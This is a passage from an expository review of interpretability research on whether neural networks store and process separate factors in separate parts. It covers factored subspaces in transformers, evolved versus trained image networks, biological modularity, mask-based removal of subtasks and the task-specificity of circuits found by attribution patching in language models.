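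Two things limit what the count of 11 shows. It excludes the last 5% of the variation, which could include joint information that matters for prediction, like the hard feature in the small classifier that Lampinen and colleagues describe. Shai and colleagues also measured activations without removing any of the subspaces to see what would stop working, so they tested what *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls representation formation, not representation use. They argue that the network probably uses the subspaces throughout, because the subspaces are present from the token table onwards.

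### When the factors are not independent

Shai and colleagues also made the factored representation worse at prediction by replacing some of the tokens with random ones. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two hidden switches are each equally likely to be up or down. A token reports both positions, but half the time a random one of the four possible tokens takes its place. If the token "up, up" arrives, the probability that both switches are up is 0.625, and each of the other three combinations has a probability of 0.125. Each switch on its own has a 0.75 probability of being up.

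If it later turns out that the first switch was down, the token must have been random, so the chance that the second switch is up falls back to 50%. A network that stored only the two separate beliefs would still put it at 75%. The noise has linked the two switches because a single unknown, whether the token was genuine, affects both.

The researchers trained transformers with noise levels from 0 to 50%. At every level, the activations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to ten dimensions. With more noise, the network slowly added dimensions and its predictions improved, but even at 50% noise the final representation looked more like the factored one than the joint one.

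Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring, strong enough to last for a while even when it makes predictions worse. Their results fit that claim, but they also fit a more general tendency to learn the most useful things first. Representing separate beliefs about the five processes probably improves predictions a lot, and representing the correlations between them only a little, so a network that learns in order of usefulness would pass through a factored stage without any special bias towards it. In the noise-free experiment, the activations briefly occupied even fewer dimensions than a factored representation needs, which suggests that the network starts with a very simple representation and then adds to it. Which explanation is right may not matter much for a network that never finishes learning everything in its data, because the weaker correlations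 would be what it fails to learn either way.

### Separate subspaces, shared attention heads

A transformer that keeps five beliefs in five subspaces does not necessarily use separate attention heads to update them. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tested this on transformers trained on the same kind of data. Some heads specialised in one factor, some worked together on a single factor, and others contributed to several. The arrangement depended on the processes, the number of heads and how training went.

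This is possible because the heads add their outputs to the residual stream, so only the total has to be right. Suppose updating factor A requires weights of 0.5 on the last token and 0.3 on the token before it, while factor B requires weights of 0.5 and 0.1. One head could read the last token and another the token before it, with each writing the right amount along A's directions and along B's. Both beliefs would then be correct and stay in perpendicular subspaces, but switching off either head would damage both beliefs.

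It is the clearest known case of separate storage without separate processing, at least if the parts are whole heads. A finer division might still separate the processing. In the example, erasing only what the first head writes along A's directions would leave B unaffected. The workshop paper measures in a similar way. For each factor's subspace, it combines the heads' attention patterns with what they write there, and this total can match the theory closely even when each head's own pattern looks meaningless. Some processing would still be shared, because changing which token a head reads would affect every factor that depends on that head.

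A real language model shows a hint of the same thing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) took the weights that determine where the model's attention heads read from and split them into simpler pieces. Most of the pieces had some weight in every head of their layer, and none was confined to a single head. The paper calls this weak evidence that the heads compute things jointly.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

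Other researchers doubt that ordinary training produces even separate storage. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A network with a fractured representation handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as if it had one procedure for counting bricks and another for counting apples. If the representation is also entangled, things that ought to be independent affect each other. The ideal is a unified factored representation, with one mechanism per concept and no interference between concepts.

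Removing a skill that is entangled with others would damage them. If the skill is instead fractured into separate copies, each copy might be removable without damaging other skills, but the skill would survive in any copies that nobody found.

The main evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Drawing each neuron's activity as an image shows exactly what that neuron responds to. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked from sets of 15. An evolutionary algorithm then made variations on the chosen networks, changing their wiring as well as their weights. Over many rounds, this process produced images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

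Kumar and colleagues converted each evolved network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then took a second network with the same layers but random initial weights and used gradient descent, the usual training method, to make it reproduce the image. The two skulls looked identical, but the neurons that produced them differed. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons were disorganized, and the symmetry appeared only at the output.

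The evolved and trained networks also differed when the researchers changed one weight at a time. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight opened the mouth and changing another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any weight produced meaningless distortions. The disorder persisted in networks that used only ReLUs. It also persisted when the researchers examined directions other than those of individual neurons, so a rotation does not seem to be hiding separate parts.

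Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that the difference affects later learning. Their simplest test was to compute the absolute value of a number x. A hand-built network computed this as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so both sides of the V-shaped graph depended on the same later weights. The researchers retrained it on positive numbers only, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 in small steps and then raising it again. After twenty rounds, the hand-built network still gave nearly correct answers for negative numbers, while networks that had learned the task by gradient descent had deteriorated much more. The evolved image networks had a similar advantage when the researchers retrained them to change only part of the picture, for example to open the skull's mouth.

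The advantage depended on whether the change suited the network's structure. When the new target was a sawtooth instead of a V, the hand-built network forgot more than the others. When it was a skull with an X painted on one side, all the networks deteriorated badly. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks also made them forget more. Lehman and Stanley attribute this to retraining, which they say used the spare neurons to build new, disorderly features.

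### How far the skull generalises

Kumar and colleagues argue that one of these images is comparable to a language model's entire behaviour, since it shows the network's response to every possible input. But the skull's mouth never opened or closed during training, so the data contained no evidence that it could move independently of the eyes. In the data of Shai and colleagues, the factors appeared in every combination. That difference may be enough to explain why gradient descent separated the factors in their networks but not in the one trained on the skull. The evolved networks also had an advantage over the trained ones, because people kept choosing images that led to interesting variations and so indirectly selected networks in which small changes had meaningful effects.

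The failure to capture the symmetry is harder to dismiss, because the symmetry was present in the data. But gradient descent can sometimes find such regularities. The networks trained on modular addition also learned from examples of a single task, and they sorted most of their neurons cleanly by frequency.

Evolution does not always find them either. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, when given a fixed target image instead of human visitors, produced more bloated networks than the original discoveries. In the skull's history, symmetry appeared long before anything that resembled a face, and later versions inherited it. The path a network takes to a solution may therefore matter more than whether it evolved or was trained by gradient descent.

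A network's design also matters. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, trained networks on the same images and repeatedly deleted neurons that duplicated others in their layer. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining neurons showed much clearer, more symmetrical patterns. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not have this effect. The result also depended on depth. The best number of layers varied from image to image, and networks with one layer more or fewer did noticeably worse. The researchers scored each network by the fraction of its weights that could change slightly without making the image unrecognisable to an AI judge. This score measures robustness as much as separation, since a weight that does almost nothing would also pass. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues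 (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, got more regular neurons from gradient descent by adding a learned penalty on disorder, so the disorder is evidently avoidable.

The evidence about language models is mostly indirect. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but in all three trials gave the total for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10. They take this to mean that the model had separate procedures for adding different kinds of objects. GPT-4 answered correctly every time, which could mean that the procedures had merged, or that the model still had several and all of them now worked. Its answers alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

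Kumar and colleagues leave open whether more data would solve the problem. They suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, and so on, to see whether it eventually learns that all skulls are symmetrical. Even if it does, they expect fracture to persist where data is scarce, such as at the frontiers of science.

### When separation pays

Biologists have a similar puzzle about why living things contain many modules when natural selection does not reward modularity directly. A module is a group of parts that are densely connected to each other and only loosely connected to everything else. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* recounts that simulations of evolution towards a fixed goal usually produce networks that are not modular. Even a network that starts out modular soon becomes less so, because it gains connections between modules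 that improve its performance.

Kashtan and Alon (2005) found an exception when they repeatedly changed the goal but built every version from the same sub-goals. For example, the goal might change from detecting whether two conditions both hold to detecting whether at least one does. The networks evolved one module for each sub-goal, so when the goal changed, only the connections between modules had to be rewired. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The model also helps explain why changing goals in this way can make evolution much faster.

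Modularity may evolve even when the goal does not change over time. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes simulated gene networks that had to produce different patterns of activity in different conditions. Modules arose because they allowed a network to gain a new pattern without disrupting the old ones. This resembles training a neural network on many tasks at once. Changing goals are also not always sufficient. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated the targets of its simulated networks and found no increase in modularity with any combination of settings, even when only half of the target changed.

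A different explanation for modularity is that connections use resources. A long nerve fibre takes material and energy, so natural selection can favour removing connections that do little. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) proposed this explanation in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that penalising connections also leads to modules within modules. Networks evolved with the penalty became both modular and hierarchical. They also performed better and adapted faster to new environments than networks evolved without it, which did not become hierarchical even when the task was.

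In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) ask when each neuron should carry one variable and when it should mix several. They assume that a neuron's activity can't be negative and that activity and large weights both use energy. Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1 and average 0. A neuron that carries s₁ alone needs a constant of 1 added to keep its activity from going negative, and so does a neuron that carries s₂ alone. A neuron that mixes the two has the activity s₁ + s₂ + b, where b must be large enough to offset the lowest sum that occurs. In this simple case, mixing saves energy if b² is less than 1² + 1² = 2.

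If both variables are sometimes −1 at the same time, b has to be 2 and b² is 4, so separate neurons are more efficient. If they never reach their lowest values together and their lowest sum is −1.2, b² is only 1.44 and mixing is more efficient. The best solution depends mainly on whether the extremes occur together, and much less on whether the variables are statistically independent. For simple linear networks, Dorrell and colleagues proved exactly when the best solution keeps the variables in separate neurons. In one of their datasets, removing a single data point changed the best solution from separate to mixed.

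The same pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. One was given an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. The network used different neurons for the two outputs when it had ReLUs and energy penalties, but not without these constraints. Leaving out the extreme combinations of region and position made the neurons mix the two, while leaving out combinations along the diagonal had little effect.

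### Which conditions language-model training meets

A joint representation of fifty factors with three possible values each would need about 7 × 10²³ dimensions, while a factored one would need 100. No network could hold the joint representation, so a language model has to represent most of what it tracks more compactly. Real factors are rarely conditionally independent, since one ambiguous word can change what a reader should believe about the speaker, the topic and the tone together. But the noise experiments suggest that approximate independence is enough for a mostly factored representation.

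The other conditions apply only in part. A language model is trained on one goal throughout, predicting the next token, and the mix of data is usually fairly steady, so training lacks the alternating goals that Kashtan and Alon studied. But different texts do call for the same skills in different combinations. A story about a shop needs arithmetic and dialogue, while a physics textbook needs arithmetic without dialogue. This is closer to the gene networks that had to produce several patterns at once.

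Ordinary training does not penalise a network for the number of connections it uses. It often includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, but this is a poor substitute because it penalises the square of each weight. Replacing one connection of strength 1 with two of strength 0.5 halves the weight decay penalty from 1 to 0.5, whereas a fixed penalty per connection would double. Weight decay can therefore favour spreading a computation over more connections, so researchers who want sparse wiring have to encourage it in some other way.

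Dorrell and colleagues' energy argument applies best to neurons inside an MLP block, and only if their activity can't go negative, as with a ReLU. The residual stream has no such limit, and standard training does not directly penalise activity. Pairs of variables also differ in which combinations of values occur. Almost any topic can occur in either a formal or an informal text, so the training data will include all the extreme combinations, but it will include very few texts about semiconductors in Old English. On this theory, topic and formality are therefore better candidates for separate neurons than topic and the age of the language.

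Most of these pressures affect how a network stores information. The strongest, the saving in dimensions, does not favor processing factors in separate heads or neurons, because shared heads can update separate subspaces. It is therefore reasonable to expect a language model to store roughly independent factors separately, but whether it also processes them separately has to be tested case by case.

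## Can one part of a task be removed from a trained network while the rest keeps working?

The most direct test of whether a network processes two things separately is to remove the part that handles one and see whether the network can still do the other. Finding that part is hard. In networks trained on modular addition, researchers can sort the neurons by frequency because they know what the solution looks like. For most tasks nobody knows this, so researchers search for the part with a second round of training.

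### Learning which weights to keep

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, search among individual weights. They train a network as usual and then freeze it. Each weight gets a new adjustable number, l_i, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

p_i = 1/(1 + e^(−l_i))

Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9. At each step, the method draws a random mask of ones and zeros from these probabilities, multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, and runs the thinned-out network on one subtask. Training then adjusts the l_i to minimise:

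error on the subtask + α Σ l_i

The second term pushes every weight towards deletion, so a weight should survive only if the subtask needs it. At the end, only the weights with probabilities above 0.5 are kept. The masks contain only ones and zeros because intermediate values would rescale the weights, which could build a new procedure instead of revealing an existing one. If α is too small, the mask keeps weights that the subtask doesn't need, and the subtasks seem to share more than they do. If α is too large, the mask deletes weights that the subtask needs.

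Keeping only the weights that a mask selects shows whether they are sufficient for the subtask. Inverting the mask deletes those weights and keeps all the others, which shows whether the network can lose the subtask and still do the rest. Only the second tests removal, and the two tests can give very different results.

### Two operations, and one operation twice

One of the networks that Csordás and colleagues studied either added or multiplied two numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. They trained both an ordinary feedforward network and an LSTM. In the feedforward network, the weights selected for addition scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication, and those selected for multiplication scored 100% on multiplication and 1% on addition. The two operations therefore look perfectly separate, until one deletes the weights:

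| Weights deleted | Feedforward: addition | Feedforward: multiplication | LSTM: addition | LSTM: multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Those for addition | 13% | 69% | 2% | 6% |
| Those for multiplication | 20% | 17% | 1% | 2% |

In the feedforward network, one of the two operations, addition or multiplication, could be removed while the other kept working, but not the reverse. In the LSTM, neither could be removed on its own. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and deleting the multiplication weights ruined both operations.

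A second network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. Deleting the LSTM's weights for the first sum lowered its accuracy on that sum to 2% and left the second at 100%. Deleting the weights for the second sum lowered accuracy on that sum to 2% and left the first at 99%. The feedforward network showed the same pattern less sharply. So the networks learned addition twice, although a single procedure could have served for both sums. Yet they had shared weights between two different operations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether tasks use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they need the same computation. Their explanation is that a network can reuse an adder only if every pair of numbers reaches it in the same format, and ordinary layers change the format of data whenever they move it.

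Duplicates make a skill harder to remove, because deleting one copy leaves the others. Each copy may also contain redundant paths. When the researchers deleted only the hidden-layer weights for one sum and left the input and output layers intact, accuracy on both sums stayed at around 90%. They suggest that the network contains several subnetworks, each able to solve the problem.

Removal worked better in image classifiers. For each of ten classes, such as airplanes or cats, the researchers trained a mask on the other nine. Accuracy on the omitted class fell by roughly half in a small network and by nearly all in a much deeper one (ResNet-110), while accuracy on the other classes barely fell. After losing the weights used only for airplanes, the small network often mistook airplanes for birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

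The deletion method probably explains much of the difference from the arithmetic network. An inverted mask deletes every weight a subtask uses, including those it shares with other subtasks, while a mask trained on the other nine classes deletes only weights those classes don't need. The second method is better suited to removing a capability, but it requires examples of everything the network should still be able to do.

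Csordás and colleagues also tested whether networks build their answers from reusable rules. They trained an LSTM and a transformer to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves, then trained masks on a set of commands in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The masked networks did much worse at combinations such as "jump twice", although the full networks could handle them and the rule for "twice" was still needed for other verbs. The researchers infer that the networks had learned extra weights for particular combinations. That may be right, but the masks were trained to preserve accuracy only on their training commands, with a penalty for keeping weights. They might therefore have removed part of a general rule if a shortcut worked on those commands with fewer weights.

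### Subroutines in images and sentences

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used a similar method and reached a more favourable conclusion. Their networks were given four images and had to pick the one that broke a rule with two conditions, for example that one shape is inside another and that the two touch. A network could learn the two conditions separately or just memorise what a correct image looks like.

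The researchers trained a mask on the "inside" condition alone, then ran two tests. In one, the odd image broke only the "inside" condition, and in the other it broke only the "contact" condition. If the network handles the conditions separately, the weights the mask selected should do better on the first test, and the network without those weights should do better on the second. The researchers repeated this with three pairs of visual conditions in two image networks, ResNet50 and Wide ResNet50. They also tested BERT-Small, a four-layer language model, on grammatical agreement between subjects and verbs and between pronouns and the nouns they refer to. All the networks learned the full rules to over 99% accuracy except the vision transformer, which the researchers left out because it never got above 86%.

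The selected weights did significantly better on their own condition in all 16 combinations of network, rule and condition, but deleting them had a significantly selective effect in only eight. Lepori and colleagues conclude that networks often implement subroutines in removable subnetworks, which is fair if "often" means about half the time. The separation was more consistent when they started from a pretrained BERT-Small instead of random weights, but pretraining made no clear difference to the image networks.

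One rule combined contact with the number of shapes. In ResNet50, deleting the weights for contact selectively harmed judgments about contact, but deleting those for number had no such effect. The researchers describe the contact subnetwork as small and the processing of number as more diffuse, but their own counts do not fit this description well. In two of the three networks, the contact mask kept between 31% and 42% of the weights it covered, while the number mask kept less than 3%. A small set of weights was enough to judge number, but the network evidently did not depend on that particular set.

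Finding a subnetwork that handles one condition and not the other is weak evidence that a network has split the task into separate parts. The researchers trained masks on untrained networks with random weights and still found such subnetworks, evidently because a search through millions of random weights can turn up a useful combination by chance. Deletion was more informative, because it did not produce the expected pattern in the random networks. But in three of the six ResNet50 cases, the overall results did not differ significantly from those for random networks.

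The reported results are also close to a best case. For each network and condition, the researchers tried 24 settings for training the mask. Among the settings that produced subnetworks with at least 90% accuracy, they kept the one that gave the greatest separation on a validation set after deletion. They reused these settings for the random networks instead of searching again, so the comparison slightly favours the trained networks.

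### Why the verdicts differ

*Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) calls the evidence from this line of work mixed. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as success, so *Are Neural Nets Modular?* and *Break It Down* conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás and colleagues wanted networks to use different weights for different functions and to reuse the same weights whenever a function recurs. They found a fair amount of separation but very little reuse. In *Break It Down*, Lepori and colleagues tested only for separation.

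The two groups also looked for different things. Lepori and colleagues point out that the earlier study divided its commands into sets of examples and never searched for a subnetwork that carries out a general operation such as "repeat". A network could have such a subnetwork and still use additional weights for particular combinations. For removing an operation, the most important question is whether such a subnetwork exists. Whether the network reuses it matters mainly because, if it doesn't, there are duplicates to find.

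A deeper objection to both studies is that masks of this kind are very unlikely to reveal the network's actual mechanism, according to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. If a weight plays no part in a subtask, removing it partly should be as harmless as removing it completely. But mask training tests only complete removal, so it may find a combination of deletions that happens to work, much as in the random networks.

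Csordás and colleagues ran a related check by applying the mask to only about half of the network's layers and restoring all the weights in the others. If the mask had created a new procedure, the masked and restored layers should not have worked together. Accuracy fell only slightly in every case except their largest feedforward network for the double sum, which may have been combining several redundant routes that the half-mask cut in two. The result is reassuring, but the test is much milder than searching for the partial deletion that does the most damage.

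Some newer work still relies mainly on showing that part of a network is sufficient for a task. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) kept only the weights that a mask had selected for one rule. The remaining network retained much of its accuracy on that rule and did worse on others. Given the random-network control, such a result alone does not show that the original network was divided in the same way.

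### A stricter standard that one network passed

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, propose a formal test for classifiers. They freeze the network and learn one mask per class, this time over whole neurons or channels. Each masked copy scores its own class, and the highest score determines the answer. The network counts as decomposable if it meets three conditions:

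- The combined copies disagree with the original network on at most 10% of difficult inputs, meaning the 20% on which the original's top two classes were closest.
- No two copies overlap by more than 50%, measured as the number of units they share divided by the number that either one uses.
- Each copy is at least 30% smaller than the original.

The first condition focuses on difficult inputs because two classifiers can have the same average accuracy but different boundaries between classes. The other two rule out trivial solutions. For example, a standard pruning method produced copies that disagreed with the original network on only 1% of difficult inputs, but the copies overlapped by up to 99%, so the method had kept nearly the same network for every class.

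Only one of the four combinations of network and dataset passed. It was BERT-small sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, with 5.2% disagreement and a maximum overlap of 36%. The same type of model failed when sorting news articles into four categories, with 21% disagreement. Two image networks, ResNet-34 and the vision transformer DeiT-small, failed when sorting everyday images into ten classes. In the image networks, every change that reduced disagreement increased overlap, and vice versa.

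Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers can largely be decomposed and that vision models are hard to decompose. But the language transformers passed one test and failed the other, on news articles, so the evidence about them is evenly split. The failure also shows that the architecture alone is not enough to make a model decomposable. The study tested language models only on text and vision models only on images, so it can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

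Passing the overlap test is weaker evidence of separate parts than it sounds. Each copy kept half of the network's units. Two halves chosen at random would share about a quarter of all units and together use three quarters, which is an overlap of about 33%. The test allowed up to 50%, so random halves would also pass, and the highest observed overlap, 36%, was close to chance. Two copies with that overlap share about 53% of their units, so deleting all the units in one would remove more than half of the other. Some copies were also unreliable on their own. The worst one disagreed with the original network on 51% of difficult inputs, and the combined answer was accurate only because the other copies compensated. The test shows that a network can be rebuilt from smaller, overlapping classifiers, which is useful for checking them one by one, but it does not show that a class can be removed from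 the original.

### Removing directions instead of neurons

All of these methods delete weights or neurons, so they can miss parts that lie along other directions. Saha and colleagues search for these at their three levels: groups of neurons, rotations and general linear maps. For recurrent networks, they train each map together with two linear readouts, one that reads the correct answers to task A from one block of the new coordinates and one that reads those to task B from another. The remaining coordinates are assigned to neither task. They then run the original network on new trials and delete one block at every time step.

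They summarise the damage in a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0)

The first two terms are the intended drops in accuracy, and the other two are the collateral drops, where a deletion harms the other task. The index is the smaller intended drop minus the larger collateral drop. Unlike the specificity gap, it doesn't let a good result in one direction hide a bad one in the other.

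One experiment used networks that saw noisy motion and colour signals and judged whichever one a cue indicated. Their accuracy was about 87% on both. Deleting the motion block lowered accuracy on motion to 50.8% and on colour to 83.6%. Deleting the colour block lowered accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the collateral ones are 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Although the scale ends at 1, even a perfect separation would score only about 0.37 on this task, because guessing gives 50% accuracy.

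This separation required a general linear map; rotations and groups of neurons both gave an index near zero. Finding the single direction that best predicted each signal did not work either. The motion direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the motion signal, and the colour direction did about as well for colour, but deleting either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

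The main experiment used networks of 256 neurons trained on eleven tasks from neuroscience. Saha and colleagues focused on two that require different computations: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. Some networks used softplus neurons, a smooth version of the ReLU whose output is never negative. Others used tanh neurons, whose output ranges from −1 to 1.

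| Parts deleted | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more careful search for groups of neurons raised the tanh result only to 0.08. Someone who examined only neurons would have concluded, as earlier researchers did, that the tanh networks were not modular. The softplus networks separated the tasks at every level, which fits Dorrell and colleagues' argument that neurons are more likely to specialise when their activity can't be negative. For softplus, the search scored lower with general linear maps than with rotations, which a perfect search would never do, so small differences in the table mean little.

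### Storage in the vision and language models

The same paper also reports that content and style separate in vision models, as do syntax and semantics in language models. Saha and colleagues trained the maps on pairs of inputs that match in only one respect, such as one scene painted in two styles, then looked up each test item's nearest neighbours in each subspace. Their abstract describes the separation as occurring "under subspace ablation", but these experiments did not ablate anything.

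In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's neighbours in the style subspace were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content subspace. The corresponding ratio for content was 5. Rotations gave ratios of about 7 for style and 2.6 for content, and groups of neurons gave about 1, which means no separation. Most other vision models gave similar results, but the ResNets separated style poorly. The methods ranked in the same order on the language models, GPT-2 XL and two smaller Pythia models, where groups of neurons again did much worse than the others.

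These are good demonstrations of separate storage, but nobody deleted the style subspace to check whether the model could still recognise objects. The paper suggests this as a natural next step. So far, the causal evidence comes only from the small recurrent networks.

### Could the search create the separation it finds?

A general linear map of 256 dimensions has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so it might be able to split almost anything. Saha and colleagues also favoured separation directly by regularly estimating during training how selective the damage would be and keeping the version of the map with the best estimate.

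As a control, they compared the learned map in each of ten networks trained on motion and colour with 100 random maps that stretched the activations by the same amounts in different directions. The learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for the random maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers reached only 0.010. In Swin-Base, maps trained on random content and style labels separated nothing. The method also failed to separate the exact content of handwritten digits from which digit each one was, as expected, since the content determines the digit.

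The controls make it very unlikely that flexibility alone produced the results, but they don't show what has been separated. The motion and colour tasks share their outputs, so the deletions can't have worked simply by erasing the finished answer to one task. They might have erased the evidence used to reach it. A network could store motion and colour signals along separate directions and weigh them with the same mechanism, and deleting one signal would still produce a double dissociation. Deleting the remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%, which is some sign that it contains a shared mechanism.

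In the most telling control, Saha and colleagues tested overlapping tasks. They paired a task of comparing two stimuli with a version that had a delay between them, and then with a version that also required ignoring a distracting input. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks. The method therefore does not find separation everywhere, but the positive result is narrow, because the pair that separated was chosen for having no computation in common. Removing a language model's ability to write malware while keeping its ability to program probably involves tasks that overlap.

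## Are the circuits found in language models specific to one task?

A language model learns a huge number of tasks, many of which overlap. Training a separate mask for each would take a lot of computation, so researchers often look for circuits with attribution patching, which takes less and scores every unit in the model at once.

### Extracting a circuit

Attribution patching approximates a simple experiment. Researchers run the model on a clean input, such as "47 + 63 =", and on a corrupted one with a different answer, such as "21 + 34 =". They then run the clean input again, but swap in one unit's activation from the corrupted run, and measure how much less likely the right answer becomes. This takes a separate run for every unit, which is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching estimates the result instead:

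score = (a_corrupted − a_clean) × ∂L/∂a

Here a is the unit's activation, and L is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The gradient ∂L/∂a measures how fast L changes when a changes slightly. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the clean input and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the gradient is 0.3. The score is −1.5 × 0.3 = −0.45, so the swap should multiply the probability of the right answer by e^−0.45, or about 0.64. Scoring every unit takes only one run on each input and one backward pass to get the gradients.

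The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, so it can miss a unit if a small change has no effect but the full swap has a large one. Li and Subramani used two versions designed to reduce this error. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted input and the clean one. RelP (relevance patching) changes the rules for passing credit backwards through the model so that none is lost between layers. Li and Subramani scored the units on 1,000 examples of each task and took the top 10% as the circuit for each example. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of those circuits.

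To find out whether a circuit is specific to one task, researchers have to remove it and test the model on other tasks. A test of necessity isn't enough, because a circuit made of components that every task needs would pass it. Testing for sufficiency doesn't rule out such shared components either, because a circuit for addition has to include them to work on its own.

### Components are consistent, neurons are specific

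Li and Subramani did this for six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in the prompt, easy and hard school science questions, and indirect object identification. Indirect object identification requires the model to finish a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Anna gave a drink to" with the right name. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Besides the specificity gap, they measured consistency, the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.

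| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency across examples | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Different examples of a task use mostly the same components, but removing another task's component circuit harms performance almost as much as removing the task's own. Removing a task's neuron circuit harms that task far more than others, but the circuit contains only a small fraction of the neurons that matter for any one example. Setting activations to their average instead of zero gave the same pattern.

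Most of the overlap between component circuits comes from MLP blocks. All six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks, although MLP blocks make up only about 4% of the model's components. The other three were attention heads with fairly general roles. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to the words that mattered for the task, such as the digits in addition or the names in indirect object identification.

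The circuits contain so many MLP blocks that the near-zero gap is less informative than it looks. With EAP-IG, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, and each of the other circuits included at least about 16. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks and included most of the model's 26. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks probably can't do any task well, so removing any of the circuits would look equally damaging, even if the tasks used completely different attention heads.

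In another, more telling experiment, Li and Subramani compared the circuits in pairs and removed the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not the other's. For five of the six tasks, this harmed performance on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. The exception was addition, where removing these components eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. So addition has components of its own, but the other five tasks do not seem to, at least among the components these methods find.

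Neuron circuits are small enough to avoid the problem with MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the average circuit had 2,242 of the model's 239,616 neurons. But removing a circuit that is specific to one task can still harm other tasks. In the same model, addition lost all of its accuracy when its own neurons were removed, and the three multiple-choice tasks lost 55% to 72% of theirs. These four tasks still lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's neurons were removed.

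Superposition could explain why neither kind of unit is both consistent and specific, since a neuron shared by several features matches none of them well. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features were about as specific as neurons (a gap of 28.3% of the original accuracy, against 29.7% for neurons) and only somewhat more consistent (17.3% against 9.4%). Most of the gain in consistency came from addition. The main advantage of using features was that the circuits were small, averaging only 226 features.

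Results on indirect object identification may explain why fine-grained circuits are so inconsistent. Removing the 256 features that recurred across the task's examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing the most important features for each example made the right name far less likely. The researchers conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary with the example. If so, the low consistency is partly due to the task, because different names need different features, and a circuit made only of recurring features leaves out the ones that produce the answer.

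The results also depend heavily on the method, which affected component circuits more than the task did. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 23% (units in both circuits divided by units in at least one), while those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 56%.

### Reuse between related tasks

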